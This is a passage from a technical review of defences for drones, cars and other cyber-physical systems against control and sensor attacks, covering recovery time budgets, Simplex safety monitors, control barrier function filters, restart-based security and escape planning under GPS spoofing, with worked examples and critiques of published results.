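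Predictions have to reach far enough ahead to be useful, but they become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Azzam and colleagues ran 500 simulated attacks for each prediction length they tried. With 15-minute predictions, the software warned of 90.8% of the attacks that caused damage before the detector noticed them. It also warned of about 4% of the attacks that the detector caught in time, which the researchers counted as false positives. False positives became common with predictions of 45 minutes or more. Every run contained an attack, so the 4% doesn't measure how often the software would give a needless warning in normal operation.

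The method also works only if there is a limit on the error an attack can hide, and a drone's position error may have no such limit. In that case, the set has to grow from the last trustworthy position fix, which is the idea behind escape time. Azzam and colleagues mention an existing method for drones that updates the set at every step, but they consider it computationally demanding.

### Fitting the response into the time left

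A warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. The system has to detect the attack, diagnose what the attacker has corrupted, and recover control, and these must together take less time than the attack needs to reach the limit:

detection + diagnosis + recovery ≤ time to the limit.

In *REPOSE*, Banerjee and Hasan (2026) simulated two masses connected by springs and dampers. An attacker corrupted the control input at 2 seconds, the detector responded at 3 seconds, and recovery took another half second, so the system was without sound control for 1.5 seconds. Diagnosis matters here because the quickest repair may not work. Clearing the corrupted data was quickest, but it left the system in an unsafe state because the controller had already used the data. Restarting the control task brought the system back to safety with a slight error, and doing both removed the error.

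The *REPOSE* software checks which of these repairs fits the computer's schedule and raises an alarm if none does. To make room, it can let a control task miss a few deadlines, for example two in every 20. In simulated workloads that kept the processor 80% busy, Banerjee and Hasan found that adding security work reduced feasibility by 0.06% with this allowance and 29% without it. However, a repair that fits the processor's schedule may still be too slow for the vehicle. Designers have to use the physical margin to determine how many deadlines a task may miss, and that number should fall as the vehicle approaches an obstacle.

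*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) extended the time budget to repeated attacks. It divides time into attack cycles, each running from one intrusion to the next. In each cycle, the controller is corrupted, then restarted or restored, and returns to normal. In the simplest version of the paper's theorem, a system that starts with a margin *c* stays safe while an attacker controls it for a time *η* if the margin shrinks no faster than *c*/*η*. If the recovered controller then rebuilds the margin at a rate of at least *c*/*τ*, the system is ready for another attack after a further time *τ*.

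For example, a drone with a 12-metre margin that loses control for 1.5 seconds can lose up to 8 metres per second without crossing the limit. If it then regains 2 metres per second, it needs 6 seconds to recover the whole margin. The drone can therefore survive repeated attacks that start at least 7.5 seconds apart, but more frequent attacks could use up the margin even if it would survive each one alone.

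In a 2022 simulation of one car following another, Al Maruf and colleagues assumed that the following car lost control for 0.4 seconds, 0.2 under attack and 0.2 during restoration. It then needed at least 0.4 seconds of normal control before the next attack. The gap between the cars kept shrinking after the controller recovered, because the following car first had to lose the closing speed it had picked up. A time budget that ends when the controller recovers is therefore too short. Al Maruf and colleagues also assumed in their framework that nobody falsifies the sensor readings, so any hidden position error has to be added separately.

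### Adding up several attacks

Many systems have several controllers that an attacker could take over in any order, or all at once. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, showed that one need not examine every combination. For each subsystem, they calculate the fastest rate *ρ* at which a hostile input can reduce the shared margin, and multiply it by the subsystem's recovery time *T*. The system is safe if

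*ρ*₁*T*₁ + *ρ*₂*T*₂ + … ≤ *c*.

The order of the attacks does not matter, because each subsystem can use up only its own share of the margin. Subsystems that can do damage quickly therefore need the fastest recovery.

The simulation has three connected rooms whose average temperature must stay between 15 and 20 °C. The attacker can take over the heating controls in each room. The recovery times are so short because the model reacts far faster than a real building.

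| Recovery times for rooms 1, 2 and 3 | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.0092, 0.0092 and 0.1009 seconds | Safe under simultaneous, successive and overlapping attacks |
| 0.0116, 0.0116 and 0.140 seconds | Too cold under a simultaneous attack |

Badr and Al Maruf blame the failure on the third room, which was still under attack when the average temperature fell below the limit. One slow subsystem can exhaust a shared margin, but this test does not isolate the third room's effect, because the recovery times of the other two rooms were also 26% longer than in the safe runs. A run with a longer recovery time only in the third room would have shown whether that room alone could cause the failure.

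The calculation for the safe runs also contains an error. To get a less pessimistic result, Badr and Al Maruf divide the margin into eight bands with different rates of loss. Their theorem requires adding up the bands with the fastest loss first. The published total, 4.85 out of a margin of 5, is close to the total from starting with the slowest. In the correct order, the published rates give a total of about 8.3. The theorem therefore does not guarantee safety even for the shorter recovery times, although the system stayed safe in all three simulated attacks.

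### A worked budget for one drone

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Without an attack, it needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop.

Now suppose an attacker commands an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared towards the wall. Detection, diagnosis and recovery take 1.5 seconds, as in Banerjee and Hasan's simulation, and nothing opposes the attack during that time. The drone then brakes as hard as it can, but the attacker's acceleration continues, so the net braking is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 metres per second squared. The attacker has also falsified the position data, so the drone is 3 metres closer to the wall than it calculates.

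| Part of the budget | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel before the drone responds | 10 × 1.5 + ½ × 1.5 × 1.5² | 16.7 m |
| Braking from 12.25 m/s | 12.25²/(2 × 2.5) | 30.0 m |
| Hidden position error | given | 3.0 m |
| **Total** | | **49.7 m** |

The attack has roughly quadrupled the distance the drone needs. The delay is the main reason for the increase, although braking is the largest item in the table. If the drone had responded immediately, it would have needed 20 metres to brake and 3 for the hidden error, or 23 in total. The delay adds the other 26.7 metres, because the drone travels 16.7 metres before it responds and needs 10 more to brake from its higher speed.

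If only 40 metres are available, the drone has to fly more slowly. For a starting speed *v*, the same steps give

1.5*v* + 1.7 + (*v* + 2.25)²/5 + 3 = 40.

The drone could slow to about 8.4 metres per second, or keep flying at 10 metres per second if it cut its total response time from 1.5 seconds to just under 1 second. Eliminating the hidden position error would save only 3 metres, which is not enough.

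At 50 metres from the wall, this drone has 1.5 seconds to detect the attack, diagnose it and recover. Dividing the distance by its speed would overstate this as 5 seconds.

The stopping distance is very sensitive to the strength of the attack. If the hostile acceleration doubles to 3 metres per second squared, the drone reaches 14.5 metres per second before it responds, and its net braking is then only 1 metre per second squared, so it needs about 127 metres to stop. At 4 metres per second squared, it cannot slow down at all while the attack lasts. A designer who is unsure how much control authority an attacker could take should therefore settle that before refining the other figures.

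### Worst-case and probabilistic margins

The drone's budget is a worst case for one assumed attack, and most attacks might be easier to detect. Suppose the drone responds within 0.5 seconds in 19 out of 20 tests and takes 1.5 seconds in the other. It would then usually need about 31 metres. A 40-metre margin would be enough in 95% of the tests but not in the slow case, which an attacker can choose every time.

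Probabilities are more useful for wind and sensor noise, which are not timed to cause the most harm. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan, Kashima and colleagues, 2026) treats noise as random but assumes that the attacker has chosen the worst plausible error. The paper's software monitors someone else's drone from outside and estimates the chance that the drone is inside a no-fly zone. It uses frequent readings that an attacker may have falsified, and less frequent, noisier readings from a protected sensor. For each new reading, the software calculates the probability of intrusion under every error the attacker could plausibly have introduced, given the reading and a known limit on the attacker. It then reports the highest probability.

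The software considers hidden errors even when there is no alarm. In simulations, it understated the risk in 0.0055% of the assessments made without an alarm. A version that considered hidden errors only after an alarm understated it in 28%, counting even minute differences. In another set of simulations, the alarm-only version understated the risk by more than one percentage point in 2.2% of assessments, and the full version never did. Yan and colleagues also tested the software in indoor flights with a small quadrotor.

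The guarantee depends on the limit placed on the attacker, which was 18 millimetres in these tests, whereas counterfeit satellite signals can shift a position by kilometres. The guarantee also weakens over time, because each assessment has up to a 1% chance of understating the risk with these settings, and there are five assessments a second. After about 40 seconds, the guarantee no longer rules out at least one understatement, unless the designer sets a stricter limit for each assessment.

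### What a single number hides

Because the suspicion metric multiplies its two parts, a value of 0.25 can mean either that a quarter of the ellipsoid is beyond the limit now or that half of it will be at the next step. Yan and colleagues instead report the severity of a warning, how far the risk exceeds the threshold, the pattern it follows and the period in which it occurred. In one of their tests, two sequences of risk had the same peak but received different warnings. The one that rose from medium to high received level 3, and the one that reached the high range repeatedly received level 4.

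The drone's 50-metre figure has the same problem. Another drone that responds instantly but faces a hostile acceleration of about 2.9 metres per second squared needs almost the same distance. Faster detection would help the first drone a great deal, but the second already responds instantly, so it needs stronger brakes, a lower speed or a way to cut off the hijacked motor.

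## How can an on-board safety monitor hold the system inside the envelope?

A margin protects a vehicle only if something on board acts on it in time. In most designs, a small program sits between the main controller and the actuators and replaces any command that would take the vehicle out of its envelope. The program has to be simple enough to verify and fast enough to run in every control cycle. It also relies on an estimate of the vehicle's state, so an attacker who falsifies that estimate can make the program useless without modifying it.

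### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the standard arrangement, Simplex, in the 1990s. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simple one that engineers have verified. The capable controller carries out the mission, while the simple one only keeps the vehicle safe. A decision module lets through a command from the capable controller only if the simple one could still recover the vehicle afterwards.

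For the car approaching the lorry at 20 metres per second, the simple controller just brakes, and the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the decision module runs ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the module has to switch to the simple controller at least 27 metres from the lorry.

*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) added protection against a crash of the computer itself. A hardware timer restarts the computer if the decision module or the simple controller misses a cycle, and the actuators hold their last command in the meantime. The decision module therefore approves a command only if the vehicle would be recoverable both after one more cycle and after one more cycle plus a full restart. If a restart takes one second, the car could travel 22 metres before it brakes, so the switch to the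 simple controller moves out to 47 metres. A slower restart leaves fewer recoverable states, and for some vehicles it leaves none.

Jagtap and colleagues consider only faults, which they assume can stop the verified parts from running but cannot change what those parts calculate. An attacker who controls the operating system could do both. Some versions of Simplex run the verified parts on a separate computer for this reason. The early versions run everything on one computer, so they protect the vehicle only from errors in the capable controller.

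### How often must the monitor check?

*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) sets out what designers have to prove. The decision module must check often enough that the vehicle cannot pass through a bad state unnoticed between checks. The simple controller must also bring the vehicle back to low risk within a stated time, without letting it enter a bad state on the way.

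An on-board safety monitor can grade risk in four levels: safer, safe, unsafe and bad. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the levels depend on its stopping distance plus the distance it travels in a few extra fractions of a second, which the designer sets. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and has extra times of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds, the level changes at 9.25, 8.25 and 7.25 metres from the crossing.

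| Distance to the crossing | Level |
|---|---|
| 9.25 m or more | Safer |
| 8.25 to 9.25 m | Safe |
| 7.25 to 8.25 m | Unsafe |
| Less than 7.25 m | Bad |

With ten checks a second, the car travels one metre between checks and cannot skip a level. If the monitor checked only every 0.3 seconds, the car could go from "safer" to "bad" without the simple controller taking over.

Nigam and Talcott proved that if the checks are frequent enough and recovery works over a single checking period, the guarantee also holds for longer times. Their software turns these two conditions into constraints covering a range of speeds and accelerations, and a solver tries to prove them. They had to weaken the strictest version of the first condition because proving it can take too much computing time. At very low speeds, the safety levels lie only centimetres apart, which made recovery hard to prove, so the final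 definition counts a slow or distant car as safer regardless.

In the car-following version, a car at the safest level can misjudge its risk at two checks in a row before it breaches the safe distance. That margin is enough for a brief sensor glitch, but an attacker can falsify the readings for much longer.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches between two controllers, so a small excess of speed can trigger full braking. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and the vehicle has to obey the rule

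*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*).

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under the command *u*. The number *α* sets how fast the vehicle may use up its margin. The closer the vehicle is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge *h* may not fall at all. In each control cycle, the safety filter takes the main controller's command *u*₀ and solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*).

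If *u*₀ already obeys the rule, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends the nearest command that does.

For the car, *h* can be the margin in metres, *x* − *v*²/(2*a*), which is also the value function from the envelope calculation. The rule then limits the car's acceleration to *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1). With the 15-metre margin, a speed of 20, brakes of 8 and *α* = 1,

*u* ≤ 8 × (15/20 − 1) = −2.

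If the main controller commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the car is already braking at 3, the filter does nothing. As the margin approaches zero, the required braking rises to the full 8.

The choice of *h* matters because, if it were just the distance to the lorry, the same rule would intervene only when the car was 20 metres away, 5 metres too late to stop. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that a valid function is hard to find for a system with many state variables and limited actuators, so it uses a method that constructs one automatically from a backup controller.

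### Recovering from a hijacked motor

A barrier function can also detect an actuator attack. In *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022) measure how fast a quadrotor is approaching its safety limits and flag an attack when the rate exceeds what normal control would allow. The detector is designed to ignore attacks that cannot push the craft past a limit. It can raise false alarms, but they prove it misses no dangerous attack, provided the state measurements are correct.

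After an alarm, the filter commands only the motors that the attacker cannot reach. It adds the worst push that the hijacked motor could produce to the barrier condition, so the remaining motors have to satisfy that condition whatever the hijacked motor does. Because the filter cannot detect when an attack has ended, it stays in this mode for the longest attack the designer expects.

In a 2022 simulation, an attacker repeatedly took over one motor of a 4.5-kilogram quadrotor for up to 0.93 seconds at a time, with at least 2.24 seconds between attacks. The quadrotor crashed without an attack detector, but with one it stayed close to 5 metres high and tilted less than 0.3 radians (17 degrees), though without control of its yaw. An earlier controller, designed for a constant attack, was so conservative that the quadrotor crashed even when there was no attack.

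The proof assumes the remaining motors have enough control authority, but the paper's figures suggest this craft does not always have it. Each motor can produce up to 27.7 newtons in either direction. If the hijacked motor pulls down at full strength, the opposite motor must do the same to stop the craft from rolling. Even at full thrust, the other two motors can then only cancel that downward pull, leaving no lift to support the craft's weight of 44 newtons. By the model's equations, level hover is possible only if the hijacked motor pulls down with less than about 5.7 newtons. With no net lift, the craft would fall more than 4 metres in 0.93 seconds. The successful simulation therefore does not show that the quadrotor could survive the worst attack the model permits.

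### Restarting before the attacker can do damage

In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) assume that an attacker may take over all the software without anyone noticing. Restarting from read-only memory removes the malicious code, at least for a while. Physical systems also have inertia, so even an attacker in full control needs time to cause a crash. The computer can therefore restart before that time is up, whether or not a detector has raised an alarm.

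After each restart, the computer keeps its network and debugging connections closed. A simple controller stabilises the vehicle while another program calculates how long the computer can safely run with the connections open. The program sets a separate timer chip to restart the computer after that time. The chip accepts only one setting per restart, so an attacker cannot postpone the next restart. Then the connections open and the main controller takes over.

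A restart time is safe if three things hold for every command the attacker could send:

- The vehicle stays within its safety limits until the restart is complete.
- The simple controller can then keep it within those limits.
- Within a set time, the simple controller brings it to a region where it can hold it indefinitely.

Suppose a drone is hovering 20 metres from a wall, and both the attacker and the simple controller can accelerate it at 4 metres per second squared. If the attacker accelerates towards the wall for *t* seconds, the drone covers 2*t*² metres and needs another 2*t*² metres to stop. The drone must be back under control within about 2.2 seconds, although it would take 3.2 seconds to hit the wall. If a restart takes 0.39 seconds, it has to begin within 1.85 seconds. At 0.6 metres from the wall, the restart alone would take all the available time. In that case, the simple controller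 keeps control and moves the drone away from the wall before it opens the connections.

Abdi and colleagues tried this in 2017 on a two-rotor model helicopter attached to a stand and on a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 °C.

| | Bench helicopter | Simulated warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time before the next restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds |
| Time to restart | 0.39 seconds (measured) | 10 seconds (assumed) |
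| Share of time the main controller can run | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The availability figures are calculated averages, weighted towards the states in which each system usually operates. In bench tests, the attackers stopped the main controller, replaced sensor readings inside the software, or switched off the rotors as soon as the connections opened. The helicopter never hit the surface below it. Under the rotor attack, however, it spent most of its time restarting or stabilising itself and made no progress along its route, so an attacker who cannot crash a vehicle protected this way may still be able to end its mission.

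The guarantee requires a clean original copy of the software, an isolated timer, actuators that carry out the computer's commands, and sensors that give correct readings. It does not cover satellite jamming. A restart does not repair the weakness that let the attacker in, so Abdi and colleagues also varied the order in which tasks start and run, to make the same attack harder to repeat.

For vehicles too fast for this calculation, they consider restarting at fixed intervals. This gives no guarantee and can even help the attacker. In one of their examples, damage is most likely around 30 or 350 time units after the system starts. Restarting every 20 units prevents the later peak but repeats part of the early risk each time. Between about 100 and 380 units, the chance of damage is higher than without restarts.

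The shared margin in Badr and Al Maruf's 2025 recovery budget is the value of a barrier function, so a designer can use the same function to filter commands and to set each subsystem's recovery deadline.

### How false readings can disable a filter

If an attacker makes the lorry appear 3 metres farther away than it is, the car's filter calculates a margin of 18 metres instead of 15 and requires braking of only 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 2. If the error reaches 5 metres, the calculated margin is 20 metres and the filter lets the car hold its speed, even though it is still running and calculating correctly from the position it receives.

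In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in flight. They flew a quadrotor around a square area 6 metres wide, with an ordinary barrier-function filter meant to keep it inside. Then they corrupted one of the position readings in four ways.

| False position reading | Ordinary filter in flight |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 m | Drone left the area |
| Random noise added | Drone stayed inside |
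| A quarter of the true value | Drone left the area |
| True value plus 1.5 m | Drone left the area |

The replacement filter compares duplicate readings over a short period and works out every state consistent with the data if one reading were false. It then chooses a command that is safe for all of those states. For example, if one reading puts the drone at 2.8 metres and another at 0.7, the filter keeps to the speed that would be safe at 2.8 metres, without having to determine which reading is right. With this filter, the drone returned to the area after each attack that had driven it out, although in the last case it then kept farther from one edge than necessary.

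In these flights, however, the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, and the attack corrupted only one copy. Two real receivers would give slightly different readings even without an attack, and counterfeit satellite signals could falsify both sets in the same way. Tan and colleagues left tests with independent sensors and physical attacks to future work.

### Allowing for the error an attacker can hide

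When an attacker controls every sensor, comparing them doesn't help, but the detector still limits how much error the attacker can introduce unnoticed. A filter can subtract the largest undetected error from its margin. For the car, allowing for 3 metres of undetected error raises the required braking from 2 to 3.2 metres per second squared.

Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, show how to calculate that allowance in advance for linear systems. Let *d* be the largest disturbance and *τ* the detector's threshold. The peak estimation error is at most

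- *g*₁*d* in normal operation
- *g*₂*d* + *g*₃*τ* under a stealthy attack on all the sensors.

The factors *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ measure how strongly disturbances and false residuals can affect the estimate. They depend on the system and the estimator, not on the attacker's strategy. If the second bound is no larger than the first, a robust filter that already allows for ordinary errors will also withstand any stealthy sensor attack.

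In the paper's example, the error bound is 2.44 × 0.5 = 1.22 in normal operation and 9.97 × 0.5 + 8.36 × 1.72 = 19.37 under attack. In simulation, a filter that allowed for an error of 1.22 kept the system safe until an attacker shifted the estimate towards the middle of the safe region. The filter then stopped intervening, and the main controller drove the system to its unsafe target state without triggering an alarm. With an allowance of 19.37, the filter kept the system inside the safe region under the same attack.

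The larger allowance makes the filter intervene much earlier, even when there is no attack. Lowering the detector's threshold reduces the allowance, and in many of the 1,000 random systems that Stafström and colleagues simulated, they could lower the threshold by a quarter with little increase in false alarms. In the worked example, though, no threshold would bring the allowance close to the normal bound. The attack cuts the estimator off from the true measurements, so disturbances alone could cause an error of 4.99, four times that bound. Redesigning the estimator to give the sensors less weight brings the bounds with and without an attack closer together, but usually makes the estimate worse in normal operation.

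For a system whose errors do not decay, such as a drone estimating its position, the bound under attack is infinite. Stafström and colleagues suggest first stabilising such a system with a local controller, but it would need measurements that the attacker cannot falsify. *Secondary Control for the Safety of LTI Systems under Attacks* (2023) similarly adds a controller that uses a small set of locally secured sensors.

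Filters for camera-based systems can also absorb only a limited amount of error. For a stated attack strength, *GUARDIAN* (2026) considers every state the system could actually be in and intervenes if a command would take it out of the safe set from any of them. Its guarantee holds only if the attack and the estimation error are small enough, so it does not cover an attacker who replaces the whole image, as in Khazraei and colleagues' lane-keeping example.

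### Filters that do not use the estimated state

Another approach is to restrict the commands without calculating the current margin. *Safety-Preserving Filters Against Stealthy Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Escudero, Murguia and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that sits between the network and the actuators and weakens some frequencies in the commands more than others. The designer calculates the filter in advance so that the stealthy reachable set fits inside the safe set and normal commands change as little as possible. The filter does not use a state estimate during operation, so an attacker cannot disable it by falsifying one.

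In a 2023 simulation with three state variables, the attacker could falsify every sensor reading and both commands. The ellipsoid enclosing the reachable states extended beyond the safe set without the filter but fitted inside it once the filter was added. The filter weakened rapid changes in the commands most, so a vehicle using it would probably respond more slowly to sudden orders, even when no one was attacking it. The method assumes a linear system and attack signals of limited size. *Safety Filters Against Actuator Attacks* (Escudero, Murguia and colleagues, 2025) develops the filters for attackers who falsify only the commands.

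The same kind of ellipsoid works less well as an alarm, because one that is too large makes an alarm less sensitive, whereas it makes a filter more cautious. Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, simulated three connected tanks of liquid. Their monitor raised an alarm when a command fell outside the range that a stealthy attack could cause while the tanks remained safe. It caught two of three attacks, but not until 17.5 and 30.3 seconds after the liquid had left its safe range, and missed the third.

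### What a filter cannot do

A filter chooses among the commands that the actuators can still carry out. With its brakes at half strength, the car 40 metres from the lorry has a margin of −10 metres, and the barrier rule becomes

*u* ≤ 4 × (−10/20 − 1) = −6.

The brakes can deliver only 4, so the optimisation has no solution. Full braking would reduce the collision speed but not prevent the collision. If nobody has updated the filter's figure for braking capacity, the filter will command only gentle braking.

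False readings can also leave a filter without a solution, because there may be no command that is safe in every state the vehicle could be in. Tan and colleagues' filter then makes the drone stop and hover, a sensible response inside a fenced area. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers have to find another safe manoeuvre, such as circling, and make sure there is always room for it.

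Even a filter that works perfectly may prevent the mission from succeeding. Suppose a drone has to fly through a gap 5 metres wide, but its position could be wrong by 3 metres in either direction. No path through the gap is safe for every possible position, so the filter will hold the drone outside until its battery runs low. The mission planner has to decide whether to change the route, get a better position fix or order the drone to return.

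## How does the mission planner use the margin?

The drone waiting outside the 5-metre gap needs a new plan, and the right one depends on why it is waiting. If its position is uncertain, a short detour past a landmark its camera can recognise may be enough. If a motor is failing, the detour would waste battery and the drone should land. The control layer has to report which part of the margin has shrunk and by how much, because a warning that the margin is low does not distinguish these cases.

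### What the control layer reports

Each kind of report limits the plan in a different way. For example, suppose a drone cruises at 10 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and has at least 12.5 metres of clear space ahead.

| Report | Constraint on the plan | For this drone |
|---|---|---|
| Braking has fallen from 4 to 2 m/s² | Speed cap | √(2 × 2 × 12.5) = 7.1 m/s |
| Position may be wrong by 3 m | Wider stand-off | Keep 3 m farther from every obstacle and border |
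| Position error stays tolerable for 30 s | Nearer landing site | Stay within 300 m of one |
| Battery lasts 60 s, but the remaining goals and the return take 70 s | Dropped goal | Save at least 10 s |
| No route meets all the constraints | Abort | Land or hover at once |

Every figure needs a stated confidence level. For normally distributed errors along one axis, "within 3 metres" at 68% confidence is equivalent to "within 7.7 metres" at 99%. A planner that treated a 68% figure as a 99% figure would keep less than half the necessary distance. Reports also go out of date. If the planner takes two seconds to find a new route, only 28 seconds of a 30-second limit remain.

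The time to the limit also depends on the plan itself. In the worked margin budget, the drone 50 metres from the wall had 1.5 seconds to respond only because it was flying towards the wall at 10 metres per second. This time alone can trigger replanning, but to choose a new plan, the planner needs to calculate the margin along each route. For that it needs the figures used to calculate the time, such as braking strength, response time and the growth of the position error.

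### Keeping a fallback open

Suppose a route runs 1,000 metres between two landing sites, and the drone's position error stays tolerable for 30 seconds after it loses satellite positioning. At 10 metres per second, the drone can fly 300 metres in that time. If an attack cuts off satellite positioning in the middle 400 metres of the route, the drone can't reach either site in time, and it is too late to replan.

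The planner has to close that gap before the drone enters it. It could add a landing site near the middle or choose another route. It could also raise the speed to 16.7 metres per second, which puts the midpoint 30 seconds from either end. But the higher speed increases the stopping distance from 12.5 metres to about 35, so the drone would need more room around obstacles.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive from proactive planners in their review of planning for road vehicles. A reactive planner follows its normal plan until the vehicle detects a fault, then switches to a fallback. A proactive planner works out a tree of possible futures. The vehicle follows the trunk, a first stretch shared by all the futures, until it can tell which future it is in, then takes the matching branch.

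Suppose an attack may have halved the braking strength of the car approaching the stationary lorry, but the car cannot tell until it brakes. A reactive planner would hold 20 metres per second, and 40 metres from the lorry it would already be too late to stop if the brakes were weak. A proactive planner keeps the trunk safe for both cases, which limits the speed at that point to 17.9 metres per second. In Zheng and colleagues' formulation, the estimated probability of each future affects how the planner ranks plans but does not relax the safety constraints, so the limit applies even if an attack is unlikely.

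A plan covers only the next few seconds, so a branch could avoid a collision at every step and still leave the car too close to an obstacle to stop in time. Zheng and colleagues therefore require every branch to end inside a control-invariant set, from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. For a car, this is often a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. The car must reach it in finite time without breaking a safety limit on the way.

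After a loss of positioning, the fallback also has to work with the remaining sensors. One system in the review, Blind Safe Stop, stops a car using only wheel speed and steering angle.

Zheng and colleagues found that designers mostly handle internal faults reactively and reserve branching for the behaviour of other road users. This approach suits random failures better than attacks, because an attacker can wait for a stretch of road where the reactive fallback no longer works. However, a branching plan grows exponentially if every fault can occur at every step, and it protects only against the futures its designer included.

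### Escape time after false satellite signals

*Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) introduced escape time to decide how long a drone can manage without satellite positioning. A drone that detects false signals should land at a secure site before the escape time runs out. If no site is close enough, it should leave the spoofer's range by then. Wan, Kim and colleagues developed a planner for the second case and tested it in simulation (*A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment*, 2020).

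The detector keeps a running score for the satellite position by adding each new squared residual, scaled for noise, to 15% of the previous score. When the score passes a threshold, the drone drops the satellite signal and relies on its inertial sensors, so its position uncertainty grows without limit.

Let *k*ₐ be the step at which the attack begins and *ζ* the tolerable error. The matrix *P*ₖ describes how widely the estimation errors may have spread by step *k*. The escape time is the smallest value of *k* − *k*ₐ for which

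*ζ*ᵀ*P*ₖ⁻¹*ζ* < *χ*²(*α*).

The right-hand side is a chi-squared threshold set by the chosen confidence. The left-hand side falls as the uncertainty grows, and once it is below the threshold, an error as large as *ζ* has become plausible. The escape time is therefore the first step at which the drone's error may no longer be tolerable. Wan and colleagues word this definition backwards, as the first time the error is within the limit.

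With a single position variable and 99% confidence, the condition is *ζ*²/*P* < 6.63. If the tolerable error is 3 metres, time runs out when the variance *P* exceeds 1.36. A drone that starts with a variance of 0.36 and gains 0.01 per step reaches that limit in 100 steps, or 10 seconds at ten steps a second. Doubling the tolerable error to 6 metres extends this to about 51 seconds, because random errors partly cancel out and their typical size grows only with the square root of time. The formula omits steady heading errors, which do not cancel out.

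To escape, the drone also needs the spoofer's location. The strength of the false signal falls with the square of the distance, but one reading fits many combinations of location and transmitter power. Wan and colleagues' software combines the last five readings, taken from different places, to estimate both. It then uses the estimated power to calculate the range within which the false signal is stronger than the genuine one.

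The planner then looks ahead beyond the escape time and searches for accelerations that bring the drone towards its goal with little effort. In the strict version of this problem, the drone must be outside the spoofer's range when the escape time ends, with a buffer for the uncertainty in both positions. Wan and colleagues proved that if the strict version has a solution when the attack begins, the drone will escape in time with a chosen probability. Sometimes it has no solution, so their simulations used a softer version, which the proof does not cover. The softer version allows time inside the range after the escape time but penalises it heavily.

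### What the escape simulations show

The simulated drone could fly at up to 5 distance units per second (the paper doesn't name the unit, but metres would suit a small drone). With a tolerable error of 3, the escape time was 12.5 seconds, or 125 steps of 0.1 seconds. The spoofer was directly on the route.

| Spoofer's range | Straight crossing at top speed | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 s | Flew past without changing course or speed |
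| 30 | 12 s | Left within the escape time |
| 50 | 20 s | Left within the escape time |
| 70 | 28 s | Left within the escape time |

In the run with a range of 30, the drone was inside the range from step 231 to step 356, exactly 125 steps. The penalty starts only after the escape time, so the calculation does not reward leaving earlier. On a real drone, the planner should aim to leave with time to spare.

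The escape time of 12.5 seconds also looks too long. With the paper's noise figures, the position variance in each direction grows by at least 0.1 at every step. After 125 steps, the position error would have at most about a 30% chance of still being below 3. The error did stay below 3 in the published run, but one run cannot establish a confidence level.

In a harder case, the spoofer had a range of 40 and switched on when the drone was already nearby. The drone left the range 11 steps, or 1.1 seconds, after the escape time. Wan and colleagues explain that success depends on the drone's distance from the edge of the range. But with the speed and acceleration limits they give, the drone could reach the edge from anywhere inside the range in under 11 seconds, so 12.5 seconds should have been enough. Either the escape time was shorter in this run, or the softer version did not find the fastest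 way out.

The simulated attack was also easy to detect because it shifted the reported position by 10 units along each axis, ten times the standard deviation of the satellite noise. A stealthy attack could have moved the estimate before the alarm went off. In the example with one position variable, 2 metres of hidden error would leave only 1 metre of the tolerance, and the escape time would be zero.

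### Returning to the original plan

Wan and colleagues' drone uses the same alarm threshold, about 10.8 with their settings, to enter and leave its emergency mode. At a score of 10.9 the drone flies away from the spoofer, but if the score falls to 10.7 at the next step, it turns back towards its goal. Near the threshold, noise alone could make the drone alternate between the two plans, which engineers call chattering. Each change wastes energy and may take the drone back into the false signals.

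Hysteresis solves this by making the emergency plan easier to start than to stop. The drone might leave its route at a score of 10.8 but return only after the score has stayed below 5 for three seconds. The switching rule that Zheng and colleagues describe has a safety buffer, so it starts the fallback before the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set, but it can still switch back and forth rapidly because it uses the same threshold to start and stop the fallback.

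The longer the drone waits to use genuine satellite positions again, the larger its position error grows. If it ignored satellite positions for ten seconds after leaving the spoofer's range, it could use up most of another 12.5-second allowance. In Wan and colleagues' design, the same alarm determines both whether the drone uses the satellite signal and which plan it follows. Separate rules would let the drone correct its position fairly soon but stay off its old route for longer.

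The old route may still be unsafe after the detector's alarm stops. The alarm may have stopped only because the drone left the spoofer's range, and the direct route to the goal may lead back into it. *Safety Constrained Multi-UAV Time Coordination* (Wan, Kim et al., 2020) addresses this by passing the spoofer's estimated location to the normal controller when it takes over again.

### Three drones that must arrive together

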